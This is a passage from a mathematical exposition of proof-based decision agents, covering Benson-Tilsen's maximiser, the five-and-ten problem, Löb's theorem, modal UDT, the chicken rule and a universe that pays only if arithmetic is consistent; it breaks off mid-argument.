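The ten-first and five-first agents only needed to know whether an action leads to 10. A maximiser needs a number for every action, and if PA proves several for the same action, the one it uses depends on where it looks first. Benson-Tilsen studies a maximiser whose source code fixes this in advance. For each action it has a list of possible utilities, and it goes down the list with its provability oracle until it gets a yes:

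```
A:  for each action a:
        for each utility u, in the order listed for a:
            if PA proves "A returns a → U returns u":
                store u for a, and go on to the next action
    return the action with the highest stored utility
```

If several actions share the highest stored utility, the agent takes the last one in its numbering. The agent "knows" its search order only in the sense that the lists are part of its source code, so PA can prove which utility it checks first.

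In the five-and-ten problem, let f be the first utility on the list for the ten, and g the first on the list for the five. We need to know nothing else about the lists.

### The order (0, 5)

Suppose the agent tries 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. Its first try for the five gets a yes, so it stores 5.

For the ten, its first question is whether PA proves t → U = 0. Since PA also proves t → U = 10, the answer is yes exactly when PA refutes t. There are two cases:

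- If PA proves ¬t, the agent stores 0 for the ten. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.
- If PA does not prove ¬t, the oracle says no to 0 and to every other wrong number. The agent stores 10 when it gets to 10 on the list, and takes the ten.

So the agent takes the five exactly when PA proves that it does. PA can verify this by inspecting the code:

¬t ↔ □¬t

The agent takes the five, although the equation also seems to allow it to take the ten if PA fails to prove that it takes the five. The right-to-left half of the equation is □¬t → ¬t. PA proves this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves ¬t. PA therefore proves t → U = 0, so the oracle returns yes for that sentence and the agent takes the five.

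Logicians knew this equation long before anyone applied it to agents. With p written for ¬t, it becomes p ↔ □p, a sentence equivalent to its own provability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leon Henkin asked in 1952 what one can conclude about such a sentence. Gödel's sentence has to be true and unprovable, but it is not obvious whether Henkin's is true or provable. Three years later Löb proved the theorem now named after him, which shows that PA proves every sentence of this kind. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* sets the same sentence as an exercise. Evaluated by steps, □p is true at step 0, so p is true at step 0, so □p is true at step 1, and so on. The fixed point for p is therefore ⊤, and the fixed point for t is ⊥.

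### Where the argument uses the order

Before introducing the lists, Benson-Tilsen gives an informal version of the argument for a proof-searching agent in general. In the notation used here, it runs as follows, with stars on the two steps that Benson-Tilsen marks as doubtful:

1. PA proves ¬t → U = 5.
2. (∗) PA proves that the agent finds this proof.
3. PA proves □¬t → □(t → U = 0), because a refuted premise implies anything.
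4. (∗) PA proves that if □¬t, then the agent finds the proof of t → U = 0.
5. An agent that has found both proofs takes the five, so PA proves □¬t → ¬t.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves ¬t.

Both starred steps go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds it". An oracle alone doesn't justify them, because the agent stops asking about an action once it has a number for that action. If PA proves ¬t, it also proves t → U = 7 and t → U = 1000. An agent that asked about 7 before 0 would store 7 as the value of taking the ten, compare it with 5, and take the ten. Step 4 therefore needs the premise that the agent asks about 0 first.

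The problem with step 2 is less visible. PA proves ¬t → U = 5, but the agent could check another number first, say −1, and PA would prove ¬t → U = −1 if it proved t. Assuming □¬t doesn't rule this out, because the argument takes place inside PA, which can't prove its own consistency and so can't exclude proofs of both t and ¬t. The problem disappears if the agent checks 5 first.

Benson-Tilsen points out that the starred steps can't hold for every agent. If they did, one could swap the two actions and prove t by the same argument, and PA would be inconsistent.

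### Only the first utility on each list matters

The general model has actions a₁, …, aₙ. Let uᵢ be the utility that aᵢ actually leads to, and let fᵢ be the first utility on the agent's list for aᵢ. Benson-Tilsen assumes that the universe is *transparent*, which means that PA proves "A returns aᵢ → U returns uᵢ" for every action.

Under this assumption the agent always stores either uᵢ or fᵢ for aᵢ. If it stores some number v other than uᵢ, PA proves both that aᵢ leads to v and that it leads to uᵢ. PA then refutes "A returns aᵢ", so it proves that aᵢ leads to every number, including fᵢ. The agent asked about fᵢ first, so v must be fᵢ. The rest of the list can be in any order. PA can carry out this argument itself, as the Löbian arguments below require.

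In the five-and-ten problem, the agent's stored numbers depend only on whether PA proves t and whether it proves ¬t:

| What PA proves | Stored for the ten | Stored for the five |
|---|---|---|
| both t and ¬t | f | g |
| t only | 10 | g |
| ¬t only | f | 5 |
| neither | 10 | 5 |

PA is consistent, so it doesn't prove both. But we still need that row because it describes step 0, where every boxed sentence is true, and what happens at step 0 affects the later steps.

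Once we fill in f and g, the four rows give an equation for t. The next table gives this equation for four search orders and evaluates each one by steps. The table is calculated from Benson-Tilsen's definitions and does not appear in the paper.

| Order (f, g) | Equation for t | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 and later | Fixed point | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | ¬□¬t | false | false | false | ⊥ | the five |
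| (7, 1000) | ¬□t | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ | the ten |
| (0, −1) | □t ∨ ¬□¬t | true | true | true | ⊤ | the ten |
| (10, 10), ties to the ten | ⊤ | true | true | true | ⊤ | the ten |

With (7, 1000), the agent stores 1000 for the five and takes it if PA proves t. Otherwise, it stores 5 for the five and either 7 or 10 for the ten, so it takes the ten. This gives t ↔ ¬□t, the same equation as for the five-first agent.

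With (0, −1), the agent takes the five in only one of the four cases, when PA proves ¬t but not t and the agent compares 0 for the ten with 5 for the five. So t holds if □t or if ¬□¬t. At step 0, □t is true, so t is true there and at every later step. This is the exchange of actions that Benson-Tilsen describes. If □t, the agent stores −1 for the five and 0 or 10 for the ten, so it takes the ten. Hence PA proves □t → t, and by Löb's theorem it proves t.

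With (10, 10), the number for the ten is 10 in all four cases. The number for the five is 5 or 10, so it can at most tie, and the agent takes the ten when there is a tie.

Of these four agents, only the one that starts with 7 and 1000, which are both wrong, ends up comparing the true payoffs, 10 and 5. PA proves neither t nor ¬t about this agent, so the oracle rejects every wrong number. The (0, −1) agent takes the ten because it has a spurious proof that the five pays −1. A spurious proof does no harm if it makes the five look worse than it is, so this agent still gets 10. The (10, 10) agent has a spurious proof that the five pays 10, and only the tie rule keeps it from taking the five.

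### The agent takes the only safe action

For any number of actions, Benson-Tilsen describes the choice with a few comparisons. Say that one number *beats* another if it is higher, or if the two are equal and the tie rule favours the action it belongs to. Then:

- aₖ is *above* aᵢ if uₖ beats uᵢ. Otherwise it is *below* aᵢ.
- aₖ *dominates* aᵢ if uₖ and fₖ both beat fᵢ.
- aₖ is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

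**Theorem.** There is exactly one safe action, and the agent takes it.

The proof first shows that whatever action the agent takes is safe. Suppose the agent takes aₖ. PA is sound and the premise "A returns aₖ" is true, so the number stored for aₖ is the true one, uₖ.

Suppose first that some action aᵢ below aₖ dominates aₖ. We argue inside PA. If PA proves that the agent does not take aₖ, then the agent stores fₖ for aₖ. It stores uᵢ or fᵢ for aᵢ, and both are better than fₖ, so it does not take aₖ. PA therefore proves this implication, and by Löb's theorem it also proves that the agent does not take aₖ. This is a contradiction, because the agent does take aₖ and PA proves only truths.

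Suppose that aₖ fails to dominate some action aᵢ above it. The agent can't have stored uᵢ for aᵢ, because uᵢ beats uₖ and the agent would then not have taken aₖ. So it stored fᵢ, and uₖ beats fᵢ. Since aₖ still fails to dominate aᵢ, fᵢ must beat fₖ. The agent stored fᵢ because PA proves the corresponding implication. PA also proves that this proof exists, and therefore that the agent stores fᵢ for aᵢ. Assume again, inside PA, that the agent provably does not take aₖ. The agent then stores fₖ for aₖ and fᵢ for aᵢ, and fᵢ beats fₖ, so it does not take aₖ. Löb's theorem leads to the same contradiction as before.

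The agent always takes some action, so at least one action is safe. Only one can be. If aₖ is safe, it dominates every action above it, and an action dominated by one below it is not safe. No action below aₖ dominates aₖ, and an action that fails to dominate one above it is not safe either.

To find the safe action, Benson-Tilsen says that aₖ *defeats* aᵢ if it dominates aᵢ, or if it is above aᵢ and aᵢ does not dominate it. Of any two actions, one defeats the other, and the relation is transitive. A single pass through the actions is therefore enough:

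```
best = a₁
for i = 2, …, n:
    if aᵢ defeats best, best = aᵢ
return best
```

Suppose the universe also offers a twenty. The true utilities of the twenty, the ten and the five are 20, 10 and 5, and the agent's lists for them begin with 0, 8 and 6. The pass starts with the twenty. The ten is below it but dominates it, since 10 and 8 both beat 0, so the ten becomes the best action so far. The five is below the ten and does not dominate it, since neither 5 nor 6 beats 8. The agent therefore takes the ten instead of the twenty.

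### A single score for each action

These definitions can be simplified further than the paper takes them. Give each action the score

mᵢ = min(uᵢ, fᵢ),

the lower of its true utility and the first utility on its list. The agent takes the action with the highest score, with ties going the usual way. In the example with the twenty, the scores are 0, 8 and 5.

This agrees with the theorem because a lower action dominates a higher one exactly when its score is better. Let aᵢ be below aₖ. By definition, aᵢ dominates aₖ when uᵢ and fᵢ both exceed fₖ, that is, when mᵢ exceeds fₖ. If mᵢ exceeds mₖ, then mₖ can't be uₖ, because mᵢ is at most uᵢ, which is less than uₖ. So mₖ is fₖ, and aᵢ dominates aₖ. Conversely, if aᵢ dominates aₖ, then mᵢ exceeds fₖ and therefore mₖ, which is at most fₖ.

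The score is the lower of the two numbers that the agent could store for the action. An agent that chooses by this score ignores any number above the action's true utility, because such a number never helps the agent take the action. The agent stores it only if PA proves that the agent will not take the action, and PA proves only true statements. A number below the true utility can keep the agent from taking the action, because by Löb's theorem, the possibility of storing it leads to a proof that the agent does not take the action.

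For the five-and-ten problem, the scores are min(10, f) for the ten and min(5, g) for the five. Ties aside, **the agent takes the five exactly when f is below both 5 and g**. Working through the steps for all pairs also shows how much one has to assume to prove the choice. Again leaving ties aside:

- If f is below 5 and below g, PA proves that the agent takes the five.
- If f is above g, and g is below 10, PA proves that the agent takes the ten.
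- If f is above 5 but below g, the agent takes the ten, and the proof needs the assumption that PA is consistent.
- If f is above g, and g is above 10, the agent takes the ten, and the proof needs the stronger assumption ¬□□⊥.

The last case doesn't occur in the table above, but it does occur for (2000, 1000), where t ↔ ¬□t ∨ □¬t. Here t is true at step 0, false at step 1 and true from step 2 onwards, so its fixed point is □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥.

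The tie-breaking rule can matter a good deal. With 0, 5 and 10 as the possible utilities, there are nine pairs of first entries. The agent takes the five for (0, 5) and (0, 10) whichever way ties go. If ties go to the five, it also takes the five for (0, 0), (5, 5) and (5, 10).

The pair (0, 0) represents a search from the lowest utility upwards, which is a natural way to write one. If no payoff is negative and every list starts at 0, every action has a score of 0, and the agent takes whichever action wins ties, regardless of the payoffs. If every list starts at a higher number, say 7, the agent is indifferent between payoffs of 7 or more, so it treats any of them as enough even though it was designed to maximise utility.

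### Which orders always give the best action

The order (0, −1) works in the five-and-ten problem only because the five happens to have the lower first entry. If the same universe paid 10 for the action with −1 on its list and 5 for the one with 0, the scores would still be −1 and 0, and the agent would take the 5. An order that starts each list with the action's true utility also works, but its author would already have to know the payoffs.

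Benson-Tilsen therefore asks which orders guarantee the best action when one knows only the actions and the possible utilities. One answer is to start every list with ∞, a formal symbol that counts as higher than any number. The score of each action is then min(uᵢ, ∞) = uᵢ, so the agent takes the best action. If there is a highest possible utility, starting every list with it has the same effect.

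Since ∞ is not a possible payoff, PA proves that an action leads to ∞ only if it proves that the agent does not take that action. Asking about ∞ first is therefore a form of the chicken rule, the instruction to take an action at once if it is provable that one will not take it. If the oracle said yes, the agent would take an action for which it had stored ∞, even though PA had proved that it would not. Since PA is sound, the oracle always says no, and the agent stores only true numbers. Agents whose lists start with the highest real utility can store false ones. The (10, 10) agent, for example, stores a false 10 for the five, although it makes the right choice.

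As a corollary, no other order gives the guarantee. Let aᵢ be the action with the lowest first entry, fᵢ. Suppose some possible utility y is higher than fᵢ, and another action aₖ leads to y. Both y and fₖ are higher than fᵢ, so aₖ dominates aᵢ and the agent never takes aᵢ, even though its payoff could be far higher than y. For example, if every list starts with 100, the agent can end up taking the 100 in a universe that pays 100 for one action and 1,000,000 for another.

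MIRI's *New report* (2014), which announced the paper's release that October, repeats the abstract's version of the result, that playing chicken is the only way for this class of agents to guarantee optimal behaviour.

The last step of the proof assumes that there is a possible utility above y, which can fail if the set of utilities has a highest member. Suppose the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, there are two actions, and ties go to a₂. If the list for a₁ starts with 10 and the list for a₂ starts with 5, the scores are u₁ and min(u₂, 5). The agent underrates a₂ only when a₂ yields 10, and it then prefers a₁ only if a₁ scores more than 5, which means that a₁ also yields 10. This order therefore gives the highest available utility in all nine possible universes, so the corollary as stated is false for sets with a highest member. For an order to always give the highest available utility,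 every list must start with the maximum, except that the list for the action that wins every tie may start with the second-highest utility. The proof works if the set has no highest member.

### What the result assumes

An oracle saves an agent time and also lets it ask about 0, get the answer no, and move on to the next number. An agent that searches through proofs one by one never gets that answer, and it meets the proofs in whatever order they turn up. According to Demski and Garrabrant, starting with the shortest proofs doesn't ensure that the agent finds the genuine ones first, because spurious proofs can be short too and hardly get longer when the universe becomes harder to predict. A genuine proof has to establish what the universe does with the action, so it should be at a disadvantage in a complicated universe. A limit on proof length also affects which proofs an agent can find.

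Transparency is easy to satisfy when the universe only looks up the agent's action in a table. It fails if the payoff depends on something that PA can neither prove nor refute. PA may then prove no implication of the form t → U = u, and the agent goes down its list for the ten without getting a yes. If the list is infinite, the agent never acts. A second program with its own oracle can be enough to cause this, because PA can't prove its own consistency and so can't rule out that the other program's oracle answers yes to every query.

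Benson-Tilsen also assumes that any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff. Without this assumption, an action the agent does not take may have no fixed utility to compare with the agent's payoff. For example, a universe that rewards provable choices could give the (0, −1) agent and the (7, 1000) agent different payoffs, although both take the ten. Changing the order of search would then change the payoffs, and "the best action" would have no clear meaning for an agent whose search order has not yet been set.

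Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that, under this assumption, the agent could get the right answer without reasoning about its own choice. Since the payoff depends only on the action, the agent could work out what payoff an arbitrary program would get for taking the ten. Benson-Tilsen chose the more roundabout design out of an interest in agents that can recognise copies of themselves by logical deduction. Such an agent has to work out what follows from each of its possible outputs, and that reasoning can be studied in isolation in the simple universe.

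Benson-Tilsen calls the corollary "some small evidence" that agents who know all the logical consequences of their beliefs may have to limit what they can know about themselves. Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't clearly avoid this problem, because the agent may still have to condition on an action to which it gives probability 0. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule, taking any action that has probability 0, may only give the rejected actions an infinitesimal probability in a framework due to Paul Christiano and colleagues. Uncertainty about the decision problem itself doesn't help much either. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent that is 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go through the usual spurious reasoning about that case.

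## An agent that searches from the best outcome down

Benson-Tilsen's maximiser goes wrong because it stores the first payoff it can prove for each action and never looks for a higher one. Modal UDT stores no payoffs. It looks for a proof that some action leads to the best outcome, then the second best, and so on, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

### The algorithm and its formula

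Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, defined the agent. (The date is that of a forum copy. Readers were already commenting on the post in November 2014.) His agent collects every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, I get this outcome", picks one with the best outcome, and takes the action in it. A fixed order of actions breaks ties, and if there are no such sentences the agent takes a default action. Fallenstein wrote the same procedure as two loops:

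```
A:  for each outcome, from best to worst:
        for each action, in the order listed:
            if PA proves "A takes this action → this outcome occurs":
                take this action
    take the default action
```

To turn this into a formula, let aᵢ mean that the agent takes action i and uⱼ that the j-th best outcome occurs. The agent takes action i exactly if, for some j,

□(aᵢ → uⱼ) holds, and □(aₖ → uₗ) fails for every pair the agent asks about earlier.

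The default action has one more alternative, in which every answer is no. With m actions and n outcomes, this makes mn + 1 alternatives. Three actions and three outcomes give 10, compared with 512 in the translation by patterns of answers. Every aᵢ and uⱼ lies inside a box, so the fixed point theorem applies.

With two actions and two outcomes, let u be "the payoff is 10". If the agent asks about the ten first and has the five as its default, the formula is the one Slepnev gives:

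t ↔ □(t → u) ∨ (¬□(¬t → u) ∧ □(t → ¬u))

The agent takes the ten if taking it provably pays 10. It also takes the ten if neither action provably pays 10 but taking the ten provably pays 5.

Slepnev builds up to this with a smaller agent that keeps only the first part, t ↔ □(t → u). This is the ten-first agent again, and he tries it in four universes:

| u is equivalent to | Fixed point for t | The agent takes | Payoff |
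|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | ⊤ | the ten | 10 |
| ⊥ | □⊥ | the five | 5 |
| t | ⊤ | the ten | 10 |
| ¬t | □⊥ | the five | 10 |

The agent gets 10 in every universe except the one that never pays 10. Slepnev calls the relation it uses between action and outcome "logical causality". Both are sentences of arithmetic with fixed truth values, so neither causes the other in the ordinary sense, any more than 1 + 1 = 2 causes 2 + 2 = 4. Demski, commenting on the post, thought the name too grand because it suggests a way to reason about any mathematical falsehood, such as π = 3, whereas the method only covers suppositions about the agent's own action.

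### What it takes in the plain problem

In the five-and-ten problem, the search stops at the payoff of 10, so modal UDT has the same equations as the ten-first and five-first agents. If it checks the ten first, t is equivalent to ⊤, and PA proves that the agent takes the ten. If it checks the five first, t ↔ ¬□t, so t is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The agent again takes the ten, but PA cannot prove this.

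In universes where no action provably leads to 10, those two agents default to the last action on their list, while modal UDT looks for an action that provably leads to the next-best payoff.

### Why spurious proofs do no harm

Suppose modal UDT takes action i because PA proves aᵢ → uⱼ. As with an agent that has a fixed goal, taking the action makes aᵢ true, so the agent gets outcome j because PA is sound. The agent checks outcomes from best to worst, so it reaches j only if PA does not prove that any action leads to a better outcome.

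In the plain problem, PA proves t → U = 10, so the search goes no lower than the payoff of 10. If the agent took the five at that stage, it would be because PA proved that taking the five yields 10. But taking the five yields 5, so PA would have proved a false statement, which its soundness rules out.

A proof of t → U = 0 makes the agent whose default is the ten fail, but it can't affect modal UDT, which would look for a proof that an action yields 0 only after finding no proof that one yields 10. Modal UDT also can't take an action because of a proof that overstates that action's utility.

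Slepnev's own test case has two yes-or-no decisions, so there are four possible actions, and only "yes" followed by "no" leads to the good outcome. PA proves that this action leads to the good outcome. The agent could prefer one of the other three only if PA proved that it also leads to the good outcome, but choosing it would make that conclusion false.

The argument also works for an agent that proves only lower bounds on its payoff, as *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) points out. When PA proves "if I take this action, I get at least u" and the agent takes the action, the agent gets at least u. Lower bounds are often easier to prove than exact payoffs.

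*A simple approach to 5-and-10* (2018) later proposed the same remedy independently. It starts from an agent that looks for a table of payoffs, one per action, which provably describes the universe, and takes the action with the highest payoff in that table. This agent can stop at a table that lists 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. The repaired agent finds all such tables and rates each action by the highest payoff that any table gives it. The true table is among them, so the agent can take a worse action only if some table gives that action a payoff at least as high as the true maximum. Taking the action would then yield less than that table lists, which would refute the table.

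The post's further claim that such an agent can never prove what it will do is right if the tables may contain payoffs above 10. If 10 is the highest payoff and ties go to the ten, PA can verify that the ten scores 10 and the five scores no more, so PA proves that the agent takes the ten.

Slepnev at first made a stronger claim, that PA proves no spurious implications about modal UDT. Fallenstein found a counterexample in the plain problem. If the agent asks about the ten first, PA proves t, so it refutes ¬t and therefore proves ¬t → U = 10. This proof is spurious, since the five pays 5, but the agent has already taken the ten and got 10. Fallenstein corrected the claim to say that **the agent gets the best outcome on its list or finds no spurious proofs.** Slepnev accepted this, and his post now claims only that spurious proofs never lead to a worse result.

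The proof is short if the universe is transparent. Suppose PA proves that some action leads to an outcome other than its real one. PA also proves that the action leads to its real outcome, so it proves that the agent doesn't take the action. It follows that PA proves the action leads to the best outcome on the list. The agent takes the first action that PA proves leads to the best outcome, and because PA is sound, the agent gets that outcome.

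### The chicken rule

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* is older and needs a separate safeguard. Like Benson-Tilsen's maximiser, it finds one payoff for each action and compares them. Before doing so, it applies the chicken rule, which takes up the first two lines of its program:

```
A:  if PA proves ¬t, take the ten
    if PA proves t, take the five
    for each action, find a payoff that it provably leads to
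    take the action with the higher payoff
```

Benson-Tilsen credits the rule to Nesov. In the comments on the 2011 post, Nesov recalled formulating it that April, for agents without oracles, as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". When Slepnev later described a thought experiment with an oracle, Nesov noticed that it gave a much cleaner result there.

The rule prevents PA from proving a false payoff for taking the ten, such as t → U = 0. PA also proves t → U = 10, so it would then prove ¬t, and the first line of the program would make the agent take the ten. PA would have proved a falsehood, which is impossible because PA is sound. The same argument rules out false payoffs for taking the five, so the agent finds the payoffs 10 and 5 and takes the ten. The post applies the argument to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that runs the agent's program,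 and shows that the agent takes only one box, which then contains 1,000,000.

For the modal form, note that the agent takes the ten in two cases: PA proves ¬t, or it proves neither ¬t nor t. With the check on the ten first, this comes to

t ↔ □¬t ∨ ¬□t.

| Step | □¬t | □t | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | true |

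At step 0, □¬t and □t are both true, and the check on the ten comes first, so the agent takes the ten. That makes □¬t false from step 1 on. At step 1, □t is still true, so the second check makes the agent take the five. From step 2 on, neither check applies, and the agent takes the ten because it pays more.

The fixed point is □⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥, the same formula as for Benson-Tilsen's agent whose lists begin with 2000 and 1000. Proving that the agent takes the ten requires assuming ¬□□⊥, which means that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. The consistency of PA is not enough, since t is false at step 1. If the agent checks the five first, the equation is t ↔ ¬□t, and consistency is enough.

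The same calculation works for any number of actions in a universe that looks up the payoff in a table. With m actions, the agent takes the first one it checks at step 0, the second at step 1, and so on. From step m on, it takes the best action. For each action, the statement that the agent takes it is therefore true at some step, and its negation is false at that step. A sentence that is false at some step is not a theorem, so PA refutes none of the actions.

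The table also explains a correction to the 2011 post. Slepnev first wrote that PA would be inconsistent if the rule ever came into play, and a reader pointed out that it need only be unsound. If PA proved ¬t, the agent would take the ten, PA could verify this from the source code, and PA would be inconsistent because it would prove both t and ¬t. If PA proved t, the agent would take the five in response only if the check on the ten had failed, and PA can't prove that it failed, because that would require PA to prove its own consistency. Commenters worked out that in this case the stronger theory consisting of PA and the axiom "PA is consistent" would be inconsistent instead, which is what □□⊥ means.

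### How modal UDT contains the rule

Modal UDT has no chicken rule. In the comments on his 2014 post, Slepnev remarked that the rule "is gone now" and that he couldn't remember why they had needed it. Fallenstein explained that the 2011 agent looks for only one payoff per action, so it can find a wrong payoff instead of the right one. Modal UDT would reach the highest provable payoff first.

Demski observed that the new agent still contains a sort of chicken rule. If PA refutes an action, it proves that the action leads to the best outcome, and this gives modal UDT a reason to take it. (Fallenstein had first heard the idea from Will Sawin.)

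In one case the two agents have exactly the same formula. Put a payoff of 20 at the top of modal UDT's list, although neither banknote pays it, and let the agent ask about the ten first:

- The first question is □(t → U = 20). PA knows that the ten pays 10, so this is equivalent to □¬t. On a yes, the agent takes the ten.
- The second is □(¬t → U = 20), which is equivalent to □t. On a yes, the agent takes the five.
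- The third is □(t → U = 10). The answer is yes, and the agent takes the ten.

This gives t ↔ □¬t ∨ ¬□t. The questions about an unattainable payoff do the work of the two checks.

Without the 20, the implicit rule is weaker. PA proves that the ten-first version of modal UDT does not take the five, and an agent with an explicit chicken rule would respond to such a proof by taking the five. Modal UDT still takes the ten, because the first proof it finds is that taking the ten pays 10. PA can therefore prove what this agent chooses, but it can never do so for an agent that follows the explicit rule.

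The agents also differ when PA can't prove what some action leads to. The 2011 agent then fails because it needs a provable payoff for every action, while modal UDT needs a proof about only one. A commenter proposed relaxing the 2011 agent's requirement by counting unprovable payoffs as 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the result optimal.

### The rule as a sentence of arithmetic

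The rule doesn't depend on programs or oracles. Gödel's diagonal method supplies a sentence t for which PA proves

t ↔ □¬t ∨ (¬□t ∧ B),

where B means that there are numbers x > y such that PA proves both t → U = x and ¬t → U = y. This sentence behaves like an agent that plays chicken and otherwise takes the ten if it provably pays more. B ranges over all numbers, so the definition needs no finite list of payoffs, but it also goes beyond the language of GL. In the five-and-ten problem this causes no difficulty. PA proves B, with 10 for x and 5 for y, and what remains is t ↔ □¬t ∨ ¬□t.

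This sentence treats the two actions differently, since it makes the ten depend on a proof. One should therefore check the opposite arrangement, in which the agent takes the five if the five provably pays more and otherwise takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant's agent works this way, and without the rule it takes the five. With the rule, the equation becomes

t ↔ □¬t ∨ (¬□t ∧ ¬C),

where C means that PA proves ¬t → U = x and t → U = y for some x > y. At least one of these payoffs must be wrong, because the true ones are 5 and 10. A provable wrong payoff means that PA refutes the action, so C implies □t or □¬t. Once the two checks have failed, C is false and the agent takes the ten. The equation reduces to t ↔ □¬t ∨ ¬□t again, so adding the rule is enough to cure this agent.

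Two copies of such an agent cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if PA can prove they are copies. Let t mean "I cooperate". PA proves that t leads to mutual cooperation and ¬t to mutual defection. Mutual cooperation is better for each agent, so the choice has the same form as the five-and-ten problem.

### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfactory because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It keeps PA from proving what it will do by threatening to do the opposite. PA therefore can't prove that the agent takes the ten, but a stronger theory, such as PA with the axiom ¬□□⊥, can. PA still proves the conditionals t → U = 10 and ¬t → U = 5, which are all the agent needs to choose. PA can't prove that these are the only payoffs it proves for the two actions. That would amount to proving its own consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves every payoff.

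*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* presents it as an advantage that the formal system can't prove what the agent will choose. The choice is determined, but the agent can still treat both actions as open. One commenter hoped to use this as a general theory of counterfactuals, because the rule makes PA consistent with each of the agent's possible actions. The same commenter then noticed a simpler way to get this consistency, which is to replace the agent with an equivalent one whose choice can't be proved in PA. That requires finding every instance of the agent in the universe, which is much of the original difficulty.

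Benson-Tilsen also asks whether an agent that could edit its own source code would delete the rule. If PA is sound, the rule never makes the agent do anything, so it looks like dead code. But deleting it can change what PA proves about the agent, and an agent that searches in the order (0, 5) would switch from taking the ten to taking the five. It is an open question whether the agent would see this before making the edit. Modal UDT has no separate line to delete, although an agent that can edit its code could also change the order in which it considers outcomes.

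Benson-Tilsen also doubts that the rule extends easily to probabilities, but Demski saw a use for it there. An evidential decision theorist rates each action by its expected payoff conditional on taking it. Calculating this means dividing by the action's probability, and the rule is meant to keep that probability from being zero. Demski also suggested keeping modal UDT's search but using expected payoffs as the outcomes, or lower bounds on them where exact values are too hard to compute. This handles uncertainty about the universe if the agent knows the probabilities, but not uncertainty about what follows logically from its own beliefs.

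A later post, *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, calls the rule a hack that misses some spurious proofs. Its example is an agent that always visualises a number just before choosing it. From brain scans, one might prove that the agent will visualise 5 without first proving that it will take the five. One can also prove that if it takes the ten, it will visualise 10. Assuming that it takes the ten then leads to a contradiction, so one can prove, for any payoff, that taking the ten would yield it. The post makes the same argument with a perfect predictor instead of the mental image.

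This objection fails for an agent with an oracle. If PA proves that the agent visualises only 5, and that it visualises 10 if it takes the ten, then PA proves ¬t. The oracle reports that a proof exists, however the proof is derived, so the rule applies. The objection is more serious for an agent with a proof limit, which might find the spurious payoff without finding the proof of ¬t. The post is also right that the rule excludes one kind of contradiction without defining a correct counterfactual.

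The agent's opacity is a handicap when its payoff depends on another agent of the same kind. In the discussion of *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, Slepnev expected two such reasoners to be unpredictable to each other, so that neither could prove enough about the consequences of its actions to choose. He described modal UDT as "single player only". The post's author disagreed, citing the work on modal agents in the prisoner's dilemma, and sketched how agents in symmetrical positions might still reach agreement. The sketch relies on symmetry arguments and in places on one agent assuming that the other is consistent. The definition of modal UDT includes neither assumption.

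## A ten paid only if arithmetic is consistent

Modal UDT acts only on implications that are true, so a spurious proof can't trick it into taking the five. It can still miss the ten if PA doesn't prove that taking the ten pays. The forum post *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a universe in which the value of the ten depends on a fact that is true but unprovable in PA:

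```
U:  if A takes the ten:
        if PA is consistent, return 10
        otherwise return 0
    otherwise return 5
```

PA is consistent, so taking the ten really does pay 10. As formulas, the payoffs are:

- U = 10 ↔ t ∧ ¬□⊥
- U = 5 ↔ ¬t
- U = 0 ↔ t ∧ □⊥

### What modal UDT takes

Let modal UDT ask about the ten before the five at each payoff. Its questions, simplified with the three formulas above, are:

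1. Does the ten provably pay 10? This is □(t → ¬□⊥). On a yes, the agent takes the ten.
2. Does the five provably pay 10? It never does, so this is equivalent to □t. On a yes, the agent takes the five.
3. Does the ten provably pay 5? This is equivalent to □¬t. On a yes, the agent takes the ten.
4. Does the five provably pay 5? The answer is always yes, and the agent takes the five.

| Step | □⊥ | □(t → ¬□⊥) | □t | □¬t | t | Payoff |
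|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true | true | 0 |
| 1 | false | false | true | false | false | 5 |
| 2 | false | false | false | false | false | 5 |
| 3 | false | false | false | false | false | 5 |

The columns for t and □⊥ are the same, so the fixed point for t is □⊥. Since □⊥ is false, the agent takes the five and gets 5.

At step 0, the answer to every question is yes, so the agent takes the ten, which pays 0 because step 0 corresponds to an inconsistent PA. So t → U = 10 is false at step 0, and PA can't prove it. The agent in the post is simpler than modal UDT because it asks only the first question and takes the five if the answer is no. Its equation is t ↔ □(t → ¬□⊥), which has the same fixed point.

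The order in which modal UDT checks the actions matters. If it checks the five first, it takes the five at step 0. The statement t → ¬□⊥ then holds at step 0 because t is false, and at every later step because □⊥ is false. So PA proves it, the agent takes the ten from step 1 onwards, and t is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The agent would take the five if PA were inconsistent, so its taking the ten implies that PA is consistent. PA can prove that implication without proving its own consistency. An earlier version of the example used an agent that plays chicken and checks the five first, but the same calculation shows that that agent would in fact take the ten.

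### Proof length as a test of counterfactuals

The universe was designed as a counterexample to a conjecture that Scott Garrabrant made at a MIRI workshop. The conjecture was roughly that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is what would really follow if φ were the case. A proof of φ → ψ isn't enough by itself, because it may be spurious. The hope was that comparing its length with that of the opposite proof would pick out the genuine consequences. Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter", "shortest proof" and "what would really follow" undefined, and offered the comparison only as a sufficient condition. Participants at first found the conjecture implausible, but had such trouble refuting it that they nicknamed it the "trolljecture".

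For the agent that takes the five here, PA proves t → U = 0. This is immediate from the fixed point, because t implies □⊥ and the ten pays 0 if □⊥. The post derives it without calculating the fixed point, by reasoning inside PA about its simpler agent:

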